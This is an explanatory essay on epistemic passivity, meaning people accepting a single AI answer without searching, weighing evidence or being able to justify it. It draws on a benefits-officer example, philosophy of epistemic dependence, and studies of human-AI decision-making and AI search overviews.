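# Epistemic passivity: when one AI answer replaces searching, weighing and justifying

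## What epistemic passivity means and where the idea comes from

Epistemic passivity is the state of accepting a finished answer without searching for evidence, weighing alternatives or having reasons for it. "Epistemic" means relating to knowledge and belief. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, used the term for what can happen when people consult a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and AI assistants. The idea matters most when someone must make or sign a decision that affects others.

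In a hypothetical case, a benefits officer asks an AI assistant whether an applicant who spent 150 days abroad in the past year is still entitled to payments. The assistant replies in a short, fluent paragraph that the entitlement has ended because the applicant was away for more than 90 days. The 90-day rule exists and the arithmetic is right, but the answer omits the regulation's exception for people who go abroad for medical treatment. The officer drafts a refusal without checking further.

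Search means looking for evidence that bears on the question, including evidence against the answer one already has. The officer would have read the regulation itself, which gives the exception a few lines below the 90-day limit. The officer would then have asked the applicant the reason for the absence, which nobody had yet done. Suppose the applicant sends a hospital letter, and the officer also finds an agency leaflet that gives the 90-day limit without any exception.

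The evidence now conflicts, so the officer has to adjudicate, which means weighing conflicting evidence or rival answers and deciding between them. The regulation outranks the leaflet, so that part is easy. It is harder to decide whether the letter shows that treatment was the reason for the journey or only that the applicant saw a doctor while away. The officer may conclude that the letter does not settle the matter and wait for a fuller one. Philosophers call this suspension of judgment, or declining to answer because one does not know enough.

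Justification consists of the reasons and evidence a person can give for a conclusion when someone challenges it. An officer who has searched and weighed the evidence can point to the relevant paragraph of the regulation and to the letter, and explain why they believed or doubted the letter. If an angry applicant calls and the officer has only the assistant's answer, they can do little more than repeat it.

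### One response in place of three operations

Quattrociocchi and colleagues use the phrase "epistemic passivity" twice and don't formally define it. In their discussion of governance, they write that what matters in high-stakes settings is whether using a model ends up "collapsing search, adjudication, and justification into a single authoritative-seeming response", not whether the model can often give the right answer. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe how this happens to a user, who receives a finished answer with no visible trace of uncertainty, conflict between sources or the evidence behind it. This format encourages passivity but does not compel it, since the benefits officer could still open the regulation.

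How a language model produces text helps explain why an answer can look finished when the inquiry is not. The model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, based on the text so far. The system picks one, and the step repeats until the answer is complete. Without web search, the model has only the user's prompt and the patterns it learned in training. With web search, software first fetches documents and adds passages from them to the prompt, and the model then generates its answer in the same way. An exception can therefore still drop out if the fetched page lacks it or the summary skips it.

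Quattrociocchi and colleagues use the term Epistemia for the wider condition in which plausible wording takes the place of evaluating a claim, and the user feels they know something without having judged it. This can happen because fluency and confidence are usually decent signs that a speaker knows the subject, and people carry the habit of relying on them over to machines. The paper cites a mock-trial study in which jurors rated the more confident witnesses as more credible and more expert. Polish is a poor guide to whether a language model is right, because its output can be just as polished when it is wrong.

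A more surprising claim is that the harm remains even when the answer is correct. If the applicant had spent all 150 days on a beach, the refusal would be right, but the officer would have done nothing to make it right and could not tell this case from one where the refusal was wrong. Suppose that of 100 applicants with long absences, 95 were on holiday and 5 were in hospital. An officer who adopts the assistant's paragraph every time will be right 95 times, but will not know which five people have wrongly lost their income.

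Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that the harm lies in habits and institutions. Even a correct answer can do damage if it trains people to accept fluent text in place of a belief they have grounds for. They expect the problem to grow as systems improve, because users' sense that a system is reliable often grows faster than the system's ability to justify it. The argument is conceptual, and the paper reports no new experiment to support it.

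People accept finished answers from doctors, encyclopedias and colleagues all the time, and could not get through a week otherwise. The authors would say that relying on a language model is different, because a colleague holds beliefs and can test or withdraw them, while a model, on their disputed view, does not evaluate claims at all. But the problem in the benefits case does not depend on that difference. An officer who had relied on a colleague's half-remembered version of the rule would be just as unable to explain the decision on the phone. Passivity is a problem here because someone else's income depends on the officer's decision, and that person may ask for reasons. When little depends on a question, accepting an answer that is nearly always right may be sensible.

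In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) describe much the same compression. They say AI systems may combine search, filtering, synthesis and presentation in a single interface, which makes uncritical acceptance easier and gives people fewer occasions to adjust their trust. They are less concerned about delegation itself. People have always used writing, numbers and machines to take over mental work, and this often led to specialization rather than decline. Gutoreva and colleagues worry about delegation without structure, where the system takes over the evaluation and nobody has required justification, signals of uncertainty or a range of sources.

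Giving the officer an "approve" and a "reject" button would not supply that structure. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026), a later response to the idea, argues that users need more than a formal right to accept or refuse a machine's proposal. They also need support in comparing claims with evidence, asking for other interpretations, and stating why they accept, reject or suspend judgment. The paper suggests judging an interface by what happens to the effort it saves. Some tools remove clerical labor and leave people more attention for difficult judgments, while others encourage people to accept statements whose grounds they can no longer reconstruct. Rejection can also be thoughtless, since an officer who distrusts all AI and discards the paragraph unread has weighed no more evidence than one who pastes it into the refusal letter.

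### From a list of results to a single answer

Concern about single answers developed around web search, before AI chatbots existed. A classic search engine returns a ranked list of documents and leaves the reader to open several and judge which to believe. By April 2005, Information Today's *Just Get Me the Answer, Please* was describing a trend toward supplying answers instead of links, such as weather, stock quotes, definitions, unit conversions and local movie times. Most of these questions have one right answer, so the reader has little to weigh.

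For some years, a practical limit kept the format within those bounds. *Direct Answers for Search Queries in the Long Tail* (Bernstein, Teevan and colleagues, 2012) explained that people had to write each type of answer by hand, so answers existed only for popular needs. The paper's own system, Tail Answers, was designed to cover thousands of rarer ones. Generative models removed the limit, so a question about absence rules for one particular benefit now gets a fluent answer even if nobody prepared one.

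Martin Potthast, an information retrieval researcher, presented the trade-off as a dilemma at a seminar on conversational search, and his summary appears in the seminar's report, *Conversational Search* (2020). In his account, a direct answer satisfies a potentially complex information need with a single reply and no further interaction. This is fast and convenient, but it risks errors and "a reduced hypothesis space for decision making", meaning that the person considers fewer possibilities. Voice assistants were the extreme case because they usually read out one answer without indicating that others existed. Potthast conceded that people apparently found the convenience worth the risk. In the benefits officer's case, the lost possibility is "abroad for treatment", which the officer never considers.

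In *The dilemma of the direct answer*, Potthast, Hagen and Stein (2021) placed the problem in the longer history of search engines, which first compiled sources that matched a query, then recommended a single source, and then extracted the answer from that source. They argued that this shift has greater drawbacks than it first appears to, for both users and search engine developers. A reader who doubts an extracted answer can still read the document it came from, but an answer that a model has synthesized from many texts may have no single source document to check.

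Shah and Bender (2022), in *Situating Search*, examined that next step while it was still mostly a proposal. They were responding to Google's plans to let people question a language model as if it were an expert. Their objection starts from a distinction between looking something up, learning about a subject and investigating it. A single answer works well for a lookup such as "How tall is Mt. Fuji?", but much of what people do with a search engine is not lookup. Shah and Bender give the example of someone who types "Who can help me avoid being evicted?" The matching pages come from state and local governments, religious and secular charities, and predatory organizations. A synthesized reply may draw on any mixture of these sources while hiding their range, so the person can't form their own view of what help exists or whom to avoid.

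They also thought that answering a question, rather than pointing to places to look, suggests a finality that the evidence may not support. A direct answer can also let a bad assumption in the question pass. In 2021 Google answered "What is the ugliest language in India?" with Kannada, which some 40 million people speak, when the sensible response was to challenge the question. The officer's question contained a less obvious bad assumption, that the length of the absence was enough to decide the case.

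The closest parallel to the benefits case is their example of a person in the United States who wants the number of a 24-hour advice nurse. The right number depends on the caller's hospital or insurance plan, but the caller does not know this. A human information specialist would ask about the plan. A list of results would at least show hospital and insurer names beside the numbers, so the caller might realize that the plan matters, whereas a single number would give no such clue. The University of Washington reported that something similar had happened to a friend of Bender's. After a long hold, a nurse answered but could not help because the friend was not on a compatible medical plan.

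Shah and Bender's argument is now partly dated. They thought a dialogue system would need science-fiction-level advances to stand in for the human specialist, but today's assistants can ask clarifying questions, search the web and attach links. Their point about format has held up better. If the assistant doesn't ask why the applicant was abroad, the officer can't tell from its single, tidy paragraph that the reason matters.

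### Automation bias, offloading and surrender

Several neighboring terms also describe people leaning on machines, and small changes to the officer's case bring out the differences.

Suppose the officer has read the hospital letter in the file and knows about the exception, but refuses the application anyway because the assistant's answer favors refusal. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available information contradicts it. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) summarizes research showing that users give automated recommendations too much weight, verify less for themselves and inherit the system's errors. In the original case, the officer saw nothing that contradicted the assistant because the officer had not looked. The two conditions reinforce each other, since a person who verifies less will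 meet fewer contradictions. But unlike automation bias, which shows up in bad decisions, passivity can persist through a long run of good ones.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues separate automation bias from Epistemia for a different reason. They argue that saying someone trusts a system too much presupposes that the system could in principle deserve trust, and they deny that language models could. A reader who rejects that view can still keep the practical distinction between ignoring contrary evidence and never having looked for any.

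Next, suppose the officer uses the assistant only to count the days between the stamps in the applicant's passport. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading, which means using physical action to reduce the mental demands of a task. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) gives everyday examples, such as tilting one's head to read sideways text or saving passwords on a computer. The officer who hands over the counting still keeps the question in mind, and knows what the number is for and what else could change the outcome. Offloading can still impair memory. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) cites three experiments, with 172 participants each, in which offloading improved people's immediate performance but worsened their results on an unexpected memory test. However, an officer who forgets a number loses less than one who never had a reason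 for the decision.

The paper on belief offloading describes a special case in which what people hand over goes on to guide their actions and inferences, unlike a saved phone number, which only informs them. The officer comes close to this by leaving the exchange convinced that 90 days abroad always ends entitlement, and applying that rule next month without asking anyone. The missing exception then affects applicants nobody asked the assistant about.

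Cognitive surrender is the concept closest to epistemic passivity. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term for adopting an AI output with minimal scrutiny, overriding one's own intuition and deliberation. They distinguish it from offloading, as with a calculator, where a person hands over a separate task. Someone who surrenders gives up control of the reasoning and adopts the machine's judgment as their own. The officer would be surrendering if they vaguely remembered that hospital stays count differently but dropped the memory on reading the assistant's confident paragraph. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses the same distinction to explain why generative AI reduced the knowledge students retained from mathematics problems, while calculators and search engines had not. The explanation is plausible, but it relies on inferring how students were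 thinking from a pattern across a population.

Many acts of surrender are also cases of passivity, but surrender describes how a person's thinking gives way, while passivity concerns what the person has done and can show for it. Shaw and Nave detect surrender in experiments by checking whether people's accuracy rises and falls with the chatbot's. A supervisor could look for passivity afterwards by asking which documents the officer opened and what would have changed the decision. A person can also be passive while thinking hard. An officer may read the assistant's paragraph three times, decide that it sounds like a rule a benefits agency would have, and sign the refusal without having looked at any evidence.

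## Deciding when an AI answer may be accepted unchecked

Accepting an answer without looking at the evidence is often rational. Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) begins with a list of things he believed without having evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburetor needed rebuilding. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, because life is too short and some of the evidence takes years of training to understand.

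Hardwig argued that a layperson has good reasons to believe a claim if they have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it. The layperson's reasons show only that the expert has done the necessary inquiry; they don't concern the claim itself. People who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs, so Hardwig concluded that rationality sometimes consists in "passively and uncritically accepting what we are given to believe". Scientists do this too. He described a physics article with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

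This apparent defense of epistemic passivity comes with conditions. The chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence. A layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. When the best experts disagree, the layperson should suspend judgment if possible.

The benefits officer does not clearly meet these conditions. The assistant's paragraph gives the officer no reason to think that anyone checked the regulation for exceptions. Hardwig's argument is also most convincing for laypeople who could not do the inquiry themselves or follow its results, but the officer can read the regulation in ten minutes, and the applicant assumes that the officer has done so.

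### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski defended a stronger form of deference, which she called preemption. According to Baril's review of the book, she held that an authority's belief replaces a person's other reasons for or against a claim, rather than being weighed with them. In her view, preemption is justified when the person conscientiously judges that beliefs taken from the authority will survive their later reflection better than beliefs they work out alone. Zagzebski thought that even thermometers and GPS devices could be authorities in this sense, so a language model might qualify if its record were good enough, whether or not it has beliefs.

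The main argument for preemption comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz and concerns track records. Suppose a source makes fewer mistakes than I do on some kind of question. If I make up my own mind first and then give the source's view extra weight, I will still sometimes overrule it, and in those cases I will err at my own higher rate. I can do as well as the source only if I never overrule it.

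Zagzebski supported this with experiments in which a subject predicts whether a green or a red light will flash. If green flashes 75% of the time, people tend to predict green 75% of the time and red 25%, which makes them right in 62.5% of trials (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time.

In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey (2018) rejects preemption. Suppose a churchgoer regards the pastor as a moral authority, and the pastor says that women are morally inferior to men. If the pastor's word replaces everything else the churchgoer knows about men and women, the churchgoer has nothing left that could make the claim seem outrageous.

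Zagzebski had considered a similar case, in which a physician tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. She thought patients would trust the physician less than their own belief that this is too many. Lackey replies that such patients are weighing the physician's word against other evidence, which preemption was supposed to rule out. The theory is also no good guide for someone whose two authorities contradict each other.

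Lackey thinks the argument from track records proves less than it seems to. A person could keep all their other evidence and still match the rats by giving the source enough weight to outweigh it every time. They could beat the rats by following the source except when they know it is wrong. Lackey therefore proposes treating experts as advisors whose word is one piece of evidence, as jurors do when they hear experts from both sides and then reach their own verdict.

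Lackey is right that people need their background knowledge to notice a bad answer. But a weaker form of Raz's worry still applies, because Lackey would also let people depart from a source when its claim is merely "highly doubtful". Doing so makes a person more accurate only if their doubts are right more often than they are wrong. An officer who has read the medical exception easily meets this condition, but one who overrules the assistant because 90 days seems a bit short probably doesn't.

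Even a source that always deserves to be believed may leave its users with no idea why its claims are true. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, gives the example of transfinite numbers, which mathematicians use to compare the sizes of infinite collections. A person can accept that such numbers exist because the proof has a good reputation, or can work through the proof and see why the conclusion follows. Hila calls only the second case "reflective knowledge".

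Nobody can have reflective knowledge of everything, so people divide the work. Commuters cross a bridge without knowing any structural engineering, and the engineers rely on equations that others have proved. In Hila's view, this works only if people meet two duties: to understand the grounds for claims in their own area of responsibility, and to keep evaluating the sources they rely on elsewhere. The benefits officer could then accept the assistant's exchange rate for a foreign hospital bill unchecked, but not its answer about the rule on absences. Hila worries that very reliable models will remove the incentive to understand anything, leaving fewer people able to correct or extend what is known.

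### A rule for checking

These duties don't settle whether a particular answer is worth the time it takes to check. A calculation of expected losses can help. It uses five quantities:

- p is the chance that the answer is wrong.
- d is the chance that a check corrects a wrong answer.
- f is the chance that a check overturns a right answer.
- L is the loss from a wrong decision.
- c is the cost of checking.

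Someone who accepts the answer unchecked has an expected loss of pL. Someone who checks it still makes a wrong decision in two situations. The answer may be wrong and the check may fail to correct it, which has probability p(1 − d), or the answer may be right and the check may spoil it, which has probability (1 − p)f. With the cost of the check, the expected loss comes to p(1 − d)L + (1 − p)fL + c. Subtracting this from pL gives the rule, which is to check if

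pdL − (1 − p)fL > c.

Suppose that a check corrects 60% of wrong answers (d = 0.6) and overturns 1% of right ones (f = 0.01), that a wrong decision costs $10,000, and that a check costs $100. If 5% of answers are wrong, checking an answer saves $300 on average by correcting errors and loses $95 by overturning right answers, for a net gain of $205, or $105 after the cost of the check. If only 1% are wrong, it saves $60 and loses $99, a net loss of $39 even before the cost of the check. With that cost included, checking breaks even when about 3.3% of answers are wrong.

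Of the officer's 100 applicants with long absences, five were in hospital, so the assistant's standard paragraph is wrong 5% of the time. Checking all 100 cases would cost $10,000. It would correct three of the five wrong refusals on average and wrongly overturn about one correct refusal, for a net gain of $10,500.

Higher stakes do not always favor checking. At a 1% error rate, raising the loss from $10,000 to $100,000 increases the average harm from checking from $39 to $390, because the check still spoils more right answers than it corrects wrong ones. A better check that overturned only one right answer in a thousand would gain $501 at the higher stakes, well above its cost.

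The rule assumes that both kinds of mistake cost the same, but wrongly refusing a sick person may do far more damage than wrongly paying someone who was on holiday. If the first mistake costs $10,000 and the second $1,000, checking a refusal at a 2% error rate gains about $110, which just covers the cost of the check. If the losses were equal, the check would gain only $22. The rule also adds up losses no matter who bears them. The agency pays for the check, but the applicant suffers most of the harm from an error, so an officer who counts only the office's costs will check too little.

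The chance of correcting an error depends on where the check gets its evidence. If the officer asks the same assistant whether it is sure, it may repeat the omission, while calling the applicant supplies a fact the assistant never had. One short question about the reason for the absence would separate most of the five hospital patients from the other 95 applicants. The officer would then face a very low risk in most cases and a very high one in a few, instead of a 5% risk in every case.

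Finally, the rule treats the quality of the check as fixed, but people may check less carefully when they expect the answer to be right. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI evaluated résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. A better assistant can therefore lower both p and d.

### When human review lowers accuracy

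There is evidence that a check can spoil right answers. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI working together scored 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g) below whichever of the two did better alone.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that people and AI together scored 0.46 above the better of the two when people outperformed the AI, and 0.54 below it when the AI outperformed people. This fits the checking rule, since a reviewer weaker than the system will catch fewer of its errors and overturn more of its right answers. The combinations still beat people working alone by 0.64.

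The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, and most did not involve generative AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also notes that the losses occurred in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating content showed gains, and that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss.

The trial *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 physicians on complex written cases. Half could use OpenAI's language model GPT-4 along with their usual reference sources, and half had only the usual sources. Raters scored the reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%.

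The physicians in the trial had a chatbot they could use as they liked, not a finished GPT-4 diagnosis to review, so the trial did not show that they made the model's answers worse. The researchers suggested that some physicians wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions, but did not test these explanations.

Later trials suggest that how people and models work together matters a great deal. *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial designed in response to Goh and colleagues' result, used a version of GPT-4 customized for collaboration. The clinician and the model each assessed the case, and the model then set out where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when the model's assessment came first and 82% when it came second, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources. The model alone scored 90%, which was not significantly better than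 either collaborative arrangement. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested 92 physicians on deciding what to do for a patient. Those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it and about as well as the model alone.

The broader pattern persists, though. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automatically updated successor to the analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, drew on far more results by October 2026. Across 1,955 comparisons, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. That shortfall was slightly larger than in 2024.

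That figure is a limited guide to whether to drop human review. Its baseline is whichever party did better in each experiment, and an office may not know in advance which that will be. Results also varied widely, and more than 90% of the variation reflected differences between studies rather than chance, so the average is of little use for predicting results in a particular office. In many such experiments, the person and the AI look at the same material, so the person can only second-guess the answer, whereas the officer who calls the applicant learns something new. Trials that plant wrong advice, covered in a later section, come closer to measuring how often a check catches an error.

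### What accuracy leaves out

Even an accurate answer can be a poor basis for some decisions. Lackey gives the example of Matilda, an oncologist whose patient, Derek, has had tests for abdominal pain. A very competent colleague reviews the results on Matilda's day off. Just before Derek's appointment, the colleague has time to tell Matilda only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. Matilda tells Derek the diagnosis. It is correct, and Lackey accepts that Matilda may know it is. But Matilda knows nothing else about the case, so she can't answer the questions Derek is bound to ask.

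Lackey calls this "isolated second-hand knowledge" and argues that it is not enough for an expert to assert something, because experts must be able to respond to challenges. Half an hour with the scans would help Matilda meet this requirement, but having more reliable colleagues would not. The officer who makes a correct refusal but has no reasons for it is in the same position. Some duties to give reasons also apply no matter how accurate the system is.

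Baril raises a related doubt about moral and religious questions. Working out one's own reasons may be part of living well, and if so, it would still have a point even with an excellent authority available.

An accuracy score also doesn't show who is harmed by the errors. A system that is right 95% of the time might make its mistakes at random, or only about people who were in hospital. In the second case, sick people bear all the harm, and a single question would have prevented most of it.

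The error rate is also hard to know. An office that stops checking no longer learns how often the assistant is wrong, and would not notice if a change in the regulation made the assistant less accurate. It could check a random sample, but that would give only a rough estimate. If an office checks 200 decisions thoroughly and finds ten errors, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 9%. With the figures used above, checking every case would be wasteful at the bottom of that range and clearly worthwhile at the top.

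### When the error rate is unknown

For a one-off recommendation there may be no sample, and sometimes there is no agreed right answer to compare it with. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose a "reliance certificate" for such cases, which records how far a model's recommendation holds up when someone varies the question. It covers choices between two options and has four tiers, numbered 0 to 3. The examples below apply it to the benefits case, where the model decides whether the entitlement has ended or continues.

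| Tier | What changes | Example | Category if the answer reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; the model gets the same question repeatedly | Ten more runs of the original question | No Warrant |
| 1 | The wording, but not the decision | The two options in reverse order | No Warrant |
| 2 | The case becomes more specific | The applicant was abroad for medical treatment | Conditional Warrant |
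| 3 | The case becomes broader or shifts to a related one | The applicant receives a different benefit | Basic Warrant |

A recommendation that never reverses gets the top category, Strong Warrant. Otherwise, the lowest tier with a reversal decides the category, regardless of results at higher tiers. In Vardi and Sedoc's tests, a second language model wrote the variations, including eight narrower cases and eight broader or related ones for each question.

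No Warrant means the person first has to find out whether the recommendation has any basis, while Conditional Warrant means they have to find out which specific situation they are in. If one of the narrower questions had mentioned medical treatment and the answer had changed, the officer would have known what to ask the applicant. But reading the regulation would have been simpler and more dependable. The certificate is more useful when no such document exists.

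Vardi and Sedoc tried the method on seven models with 100 everyday and professional questions that had no readily verifiable answer. Depending on the model, between 9 and 36 of the 100 recommendations held up completely and received Strong Warrant, and between 25 and 81 received No Warrant. More capable models within each family tended to do better.

The categories were only loosely related to the models' stated confidence. Asked whether a musician should prefer to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 tickets for a 1,000-seat venue, two models reported 100% confidence in their answers but failed both of the lowest tiers. Another model reported only 45% confidence in its choice between Spanish and Russian as the more useful language to learn, yet its answer survived every variation.

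To test whether the categories were meaningful, the researchers compared them with human judgments. About 21 people answered each question without seeing the models' answers, and they tended to agree more on questions where the models received a higher category. The rank correlation between human agreement and category was 0.37 to 0.59 for six models (1 is a perfect match) and not statistically significant for the seventh. For 40 other questions, subject experts had set or reviewed the expected category in advance. The certificates broadly followed the experts' ordering for five of six models, but matched the exact category only 30% to 60% of the time.

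This is reasonable evidence that the certificate measures something real, but the certificate is not an estimate of p, and people can agree on a wrong answer. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could give the same wrong answer to every variation and receive Strong Warrant each time. The tests can also miss the one situation that matters. If none of the eight narrower questions had mentioned medical treatment, the officer's certificate might have looked better than it should.

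Bad certificates are therefore more informative than good ones. An answer that flips when someone reorders the options gives a clear reason to look further, but one that never flips may still be wrong. Vardi and Sedoc say that the decision to act should also depend on the stakes, whether the decision can be undone, and how much work it takes to verify the answer.

### Whether models can evaluate claims or decline to answer

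All of this assumes that an AI answer can deserve some trust, which Quattrociocchi and colleagues deny. They write that language models "lack metacognition entirely", meaning that models cannot monitor their own uncertainty or errors. They say that models "must predict", whereas people can refrain from judging. They regard a model's "I'm not sure" as just another likely string of text.

*The Simulation of Judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared six language models' ratings of news outlets with expert ratings and with judgments by ordinary people. The models and the people followed the same procedure of choosing criteria, retrieving content and justifying a rating. The models' ratings largely agreed with the experts', but the models used different criteria from the people. The researchers suggested that the models might be relying on word associations where people would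 reason about context. This is a good reason not to assume that a model used sound reasoning to reach a sensible rating. However, the experiment does not show that the models did no evaluation, and it covered only one kind of task and models that are now old.

A later mathematical proof is strong evidence against one version of the premise, Hila's argument that language models only transmit information that people have already reasoned through. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to optimization problems. No human proof existed for the AI to transmit. Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

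The proof also came in a form that Lean, a program that verifies each logical step, could check. A defender of Quattrociocchi and colleagues could reply that the model proposed the proof and Lean evaluated it. Their claim may then still hold for language models on their own, but many people now use systems that combine a model with search, software tools and automatic checks.

Outside checks remain valuable. OpenAI withdrew three of 722 mathematics manuscripts over a sign error the day after posting them, as Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. The benefits officer has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean, because no program can verify that a paragraph about absences has left nothing out.

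Language models can abstain, despite the claim that they cannot. They always have to produce some text, but that text can be a refusal to answer, and some models refuse far more often than others. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often models guess rather than decline on factual questions that they fail to answer correctly. In November 2026, its article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* put the rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

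For a user, this difference can matter as much as how many questions a model answers correctly. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. If the first guesses on 59% of the other 40, it gives about 24 wrong answers, which is 28% of all its answers. If the second guesses on only 4% of them, it gives one or two wrong answers, which is fewer than 3% of its answers. The guessing rate means little without the number of correct answers, because a model that refused every question would have the best possible rate, zero, without answering anything.

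Quattrociocchi and colleagues could still say that a refusal is only a pattern of words and not real doubt, and the experiments described here can't settle that. But someone deciding whether to check an answer mainly needs to know whether the model declines when it would otherwise be wrong. If it usually does, its answers deserve more trust, whether or not its refusals reflect real doubt. Vardi and Sedoc cite research in which models' stated confidence predicted whether they were correct on questions with known answers, although models are often overconfident.

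The claim about users does not depend on the disputed premise. An officer who merely copies a system's paragraph still has no reasons to give the applicant, however well the system evaluates claims.

Without the premise, though, it is harder to argue that passivity is always a fault or that trust in a language model is misplaced in principle. If a system has a good record and declines to answer when it should, Hardwig's defense of deference applies to it. How much trust a model deserves then depends on its error rate for each kind of task.

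The prediction that passivity will grow as systems improve may even become more plausible, because as errors become rarer, fewer checks are worth the effort and people get less practice at checking. Officers who have looked up a regulation only twice in a year will probably be slower to find an exception when it matters.

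## Searching for evidence after the answer has arrived

If the benefits officer decides that the assistant's paragraph is worth checking, the officer still has to choose what to read first and when to stop, since nobody can read everything that might be relevant. An answer on the screen makes the question look settled already, so it is tempting to stop before reading anything.

### Why people stop looking

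The economist Herbert Simon used the term "satisficing" for taking the first option that meets a minimum standard instead of comparing all the options to find the best. For example, someone who needs a hotel room under $100 near the station can book the first one that qualifies. How well this works depends on the standard. The assistant's paragraph is enough if the officer only wants a rule that fits the facts in the file, but not if the officer wants the rule and its exceptions from the regulation itself.

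Information foraging theory compares people looking for information with animals looking for food. *The New Shape of Search* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) describes such theories as accounts of how people weigh effort against value when they decide where to look. Once an AI has answered, opening the regulation still takes the officer ten minutes, but it seems to offer less because the officer already has what looks like the result. That judgment is reasonable if the assistant's track record supports it, but not if the officer is relying on how polished the answer is.

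The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen offers a third explanation in *The seductions of clarity*. Nguyen points out that satisficing needs a standard set in advance, and that many everyday inquiries don't have one. People therefore need a quick way to tell when they have thought enough, and Nguyen suggests that they often use a feeling. They keep investigating while they feel confused, and move on once they feel the clarity that normally comes with understanding. They may still return to the question, but it becomes a lower priority.

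People can feel that they understand a subject when they don't. Someone who does understand it can sort cases into categories, explain them, and pass the explanations on to others. Nguyen argues that a system of thought can create a false sense of clarity by making these things feel easy. Nguyen's main examples are conspiracy theories and the numerical scores that bureaucracies use, and the scores can have this effect even if nobody means to deceive. The assistant's paragraph similarly puts the applicant in a category, gives a reason, and supplies wording that the officer can paste into a letter.

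Nguyen presents this as a plausible hypothesis that would explain many observations, not as an experimental result. If correct, it affects whether putting links beside the answer would help. Links should help a lot if people stop mainly because sources take effort to reach, but people who stop because the matter already feels clear will leave them alone.

### What AI overviews do to clicks

For many searches, Google now shows an AI overview, a generated summary with links to some of its sources, usually above the list of results. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested how these summaries affect people's behavior. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer. Each installed a browser extension that recorded their browsing for up to two weeks in January and February 2026.

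The extension randomly assigned the participants to three groups. One group of 396 people saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension removed any AI overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It redirected the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. More than 95% of people in the first two groups later said they had noticed no change or weren't sure.

Agarwal and Sen revised their figures in June 2026, and PPC Land's *Researchers find Google AI Overviews cut publisher clicks 39.8%* describes the revision. The first two groups made 68,089 searches, about 41% of which triggered an overview. In the searches that triggered one, people who saw the overview made 0.37 clicks per search on ordinary links to outside websites, 39.8% fewer than the 0.62 made by people whose overview the extension had hidden.

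The overview raised the share of searches that ended without a click to an outside site from 54% to 73%, which is 19 more per 100 searches and a relative increase of 34.5%.

When a search triggered no overview, the extension changed nothing on the page, and the two groups clicked about equally often. This is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference in clicks on the other searches. The overviews had no measurable effect on ad clicks or on how often people searched.

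The effect came almost entirely from overviews at the top of the page, where more than 87% of them appeared. Overviews lower down made no measurable difference. This fits the foraging account, since a summary at the top takes the least effort to read. But Google decides where each overview goes, so the questions that got an overview at the top may also have differed from those that got one lower down. The effect was clear for searches seeking information, but the results were too noisy to tell whether it also occurred in searches aimed at reaching a particular site or buying something.

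In the trial, people in both groups were about equally likely to hit the back button or leave a site within ten seconds, and they spent about the same amount of time on the pages. These results do not support Google's statement that the clicks people still make after seeing an overview are of higher quality, which would imply that overviews mostly remove pointless visits. The visits that disappeared were therefore probably not just quick glances, although nobody knows how many involved checking a claim.

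At the end of the two weeks, participants rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find, each on a five-point scale. People who had seen overviews gave almost the same ratings as those who hadn't, so overviews apparently brought no benefit that users noticed. The result also suggests that satisfaction is a poor guide to how much someone has looked at, since one group visited far fewer sources and was about as satisfied.

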